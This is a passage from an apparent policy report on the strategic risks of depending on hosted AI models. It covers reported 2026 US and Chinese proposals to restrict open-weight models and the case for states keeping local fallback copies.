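| A government orders the developer to stop | Access ends | Access continues unless the order also covers the host | Access continues unless the order also covers the user |
| The developer retires the model | Access ends | The user can look for a host that still offers it | No immediate effect |
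| A data centre closes | The provider may have room elsewhere | The user can try another host | Access ends unless the user has a second site |
| Demand suddenly rises | The provider may impose limits | The host may impose limits | Only the user's own demand matters |
| Somebody finds a flaw | The provider can repair it for everyone | The host can repair its own copy | The user has to repair it |

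Running a model in-house can easily be less reliable than paying for a service. If a company's only machine is down 2% of the time, the company loses about a week a year. A second machine with independent faults would cut that downtime to three and a half hours, but would double the cost of the hardware. The faults may not be independent if both machines share a building or run the same faulty software.

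### Proposals to restrict open models

Governments can't recall published weights, but they can make them harder to obtain and use. In July 2026 the United States was reportedly considering limits on access to Chinese open-weight models. On 22 July the Little Tech Association wrote to the administration on behalf of 179 founders and member companies. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, its main request was to base safeguards on what a model can do, who uses it and how it is deployed, instead of on whether its weights are public.

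The association accepted stricter rules for government systems that use a model controlled by a company in a hostile country. It opposed applying them to an American company that runs public weights on its own machines, as long as no foreign company keeps control of the model or gets access to the data. This distinction is sensible for espionage and sudden withdrawal, but it doesn't address backdoors already in the weights or people who use the model to do harm.

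Woodward and Rogoyski, whose account runs to mid-August, describe the American restrictions as only under consideration. Silicon Sands News cites an August Reuters report of wider pressure. A draft State Department letter warned 35 countries that they could not belong both to Pax Silica, an American-led group covering AI models, chips and minerals, and to rival groups with conflicting expectations.

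China was considering restrictions of its own. According to Silicon Sands News, Reuters reported that officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. The ideas included registration, security reviews and keeping the most capable models inside China, and were still under discussion in August.

A Chinese ban would affect only future models, since K3's files are already abroad. An American ban could also affect existing models by stopping American companies from hosting or using them. Either ban would make open weights less useful over time. If open models were four months behind closed ones, and no new open models appeared for a year while closed models kept improving, the gap would grow to at least 16 months.

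### Open weights as a hedge for states

Woodward and Rogoyski propose that countries without a frontier developer treat access to these models like any other strategic dependency. Important organisations should have at least two suppliers, preferably from different countries, and an open model to fall back on. They should store its weights locally, have enough computing power to run it, and regularly practise switching over. A withdrawal like the one in June would then leave them with a weaker model instead of none.

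The two researchers compare this with satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny GPS signals in a crisis, and Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States. But few countries could afford to train their own frontier AI models. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer uses about 5 megawatts, while a single cluster for training frontier models uses 25 to 35 times as much.

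Woodward and Rogoyski call a weaker national model "a floor, not parity". It may be good enough to sort security alerts or review code, but attackers might have something better. They add that the country also needs accelerators, which it will usually have to import. Still, installed accelerators keep working if relations get worse, whereas a foreign service can stop the same day.

They also warn that a country's closed and open options could both end up depending on Washington, if it restricts Chinese open models as well as American closed ones. They therefore prefer local copies of an open model to a hosted version. A local copy would still become outdated, and American pressure could discourage a country from using it.

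The June order may turn out to be an exception, since access returned within three weeks. But Woodward and Rogoyski argue that governments tend to reuse powers that have worked. There is already some evidence for this. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. However, limiting a new release is less disruptive than withdrawing a model people already rely on, and the June order is the only such withdrawal Woodward and Rogoyski describe.

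If a country lost access to the model for 18 days every five years, it would be without it about 1% of the time. Spending tens of millions of dollars on a fallback only for those days would make sense only if even a brief loss could do serious damage, or if the next withdrawal might last much longer. The cost is easier to justify if the same machines handle confidential government work every day. Regular use would also show, before the staff have to depend on the fallback, whether they can run the model.
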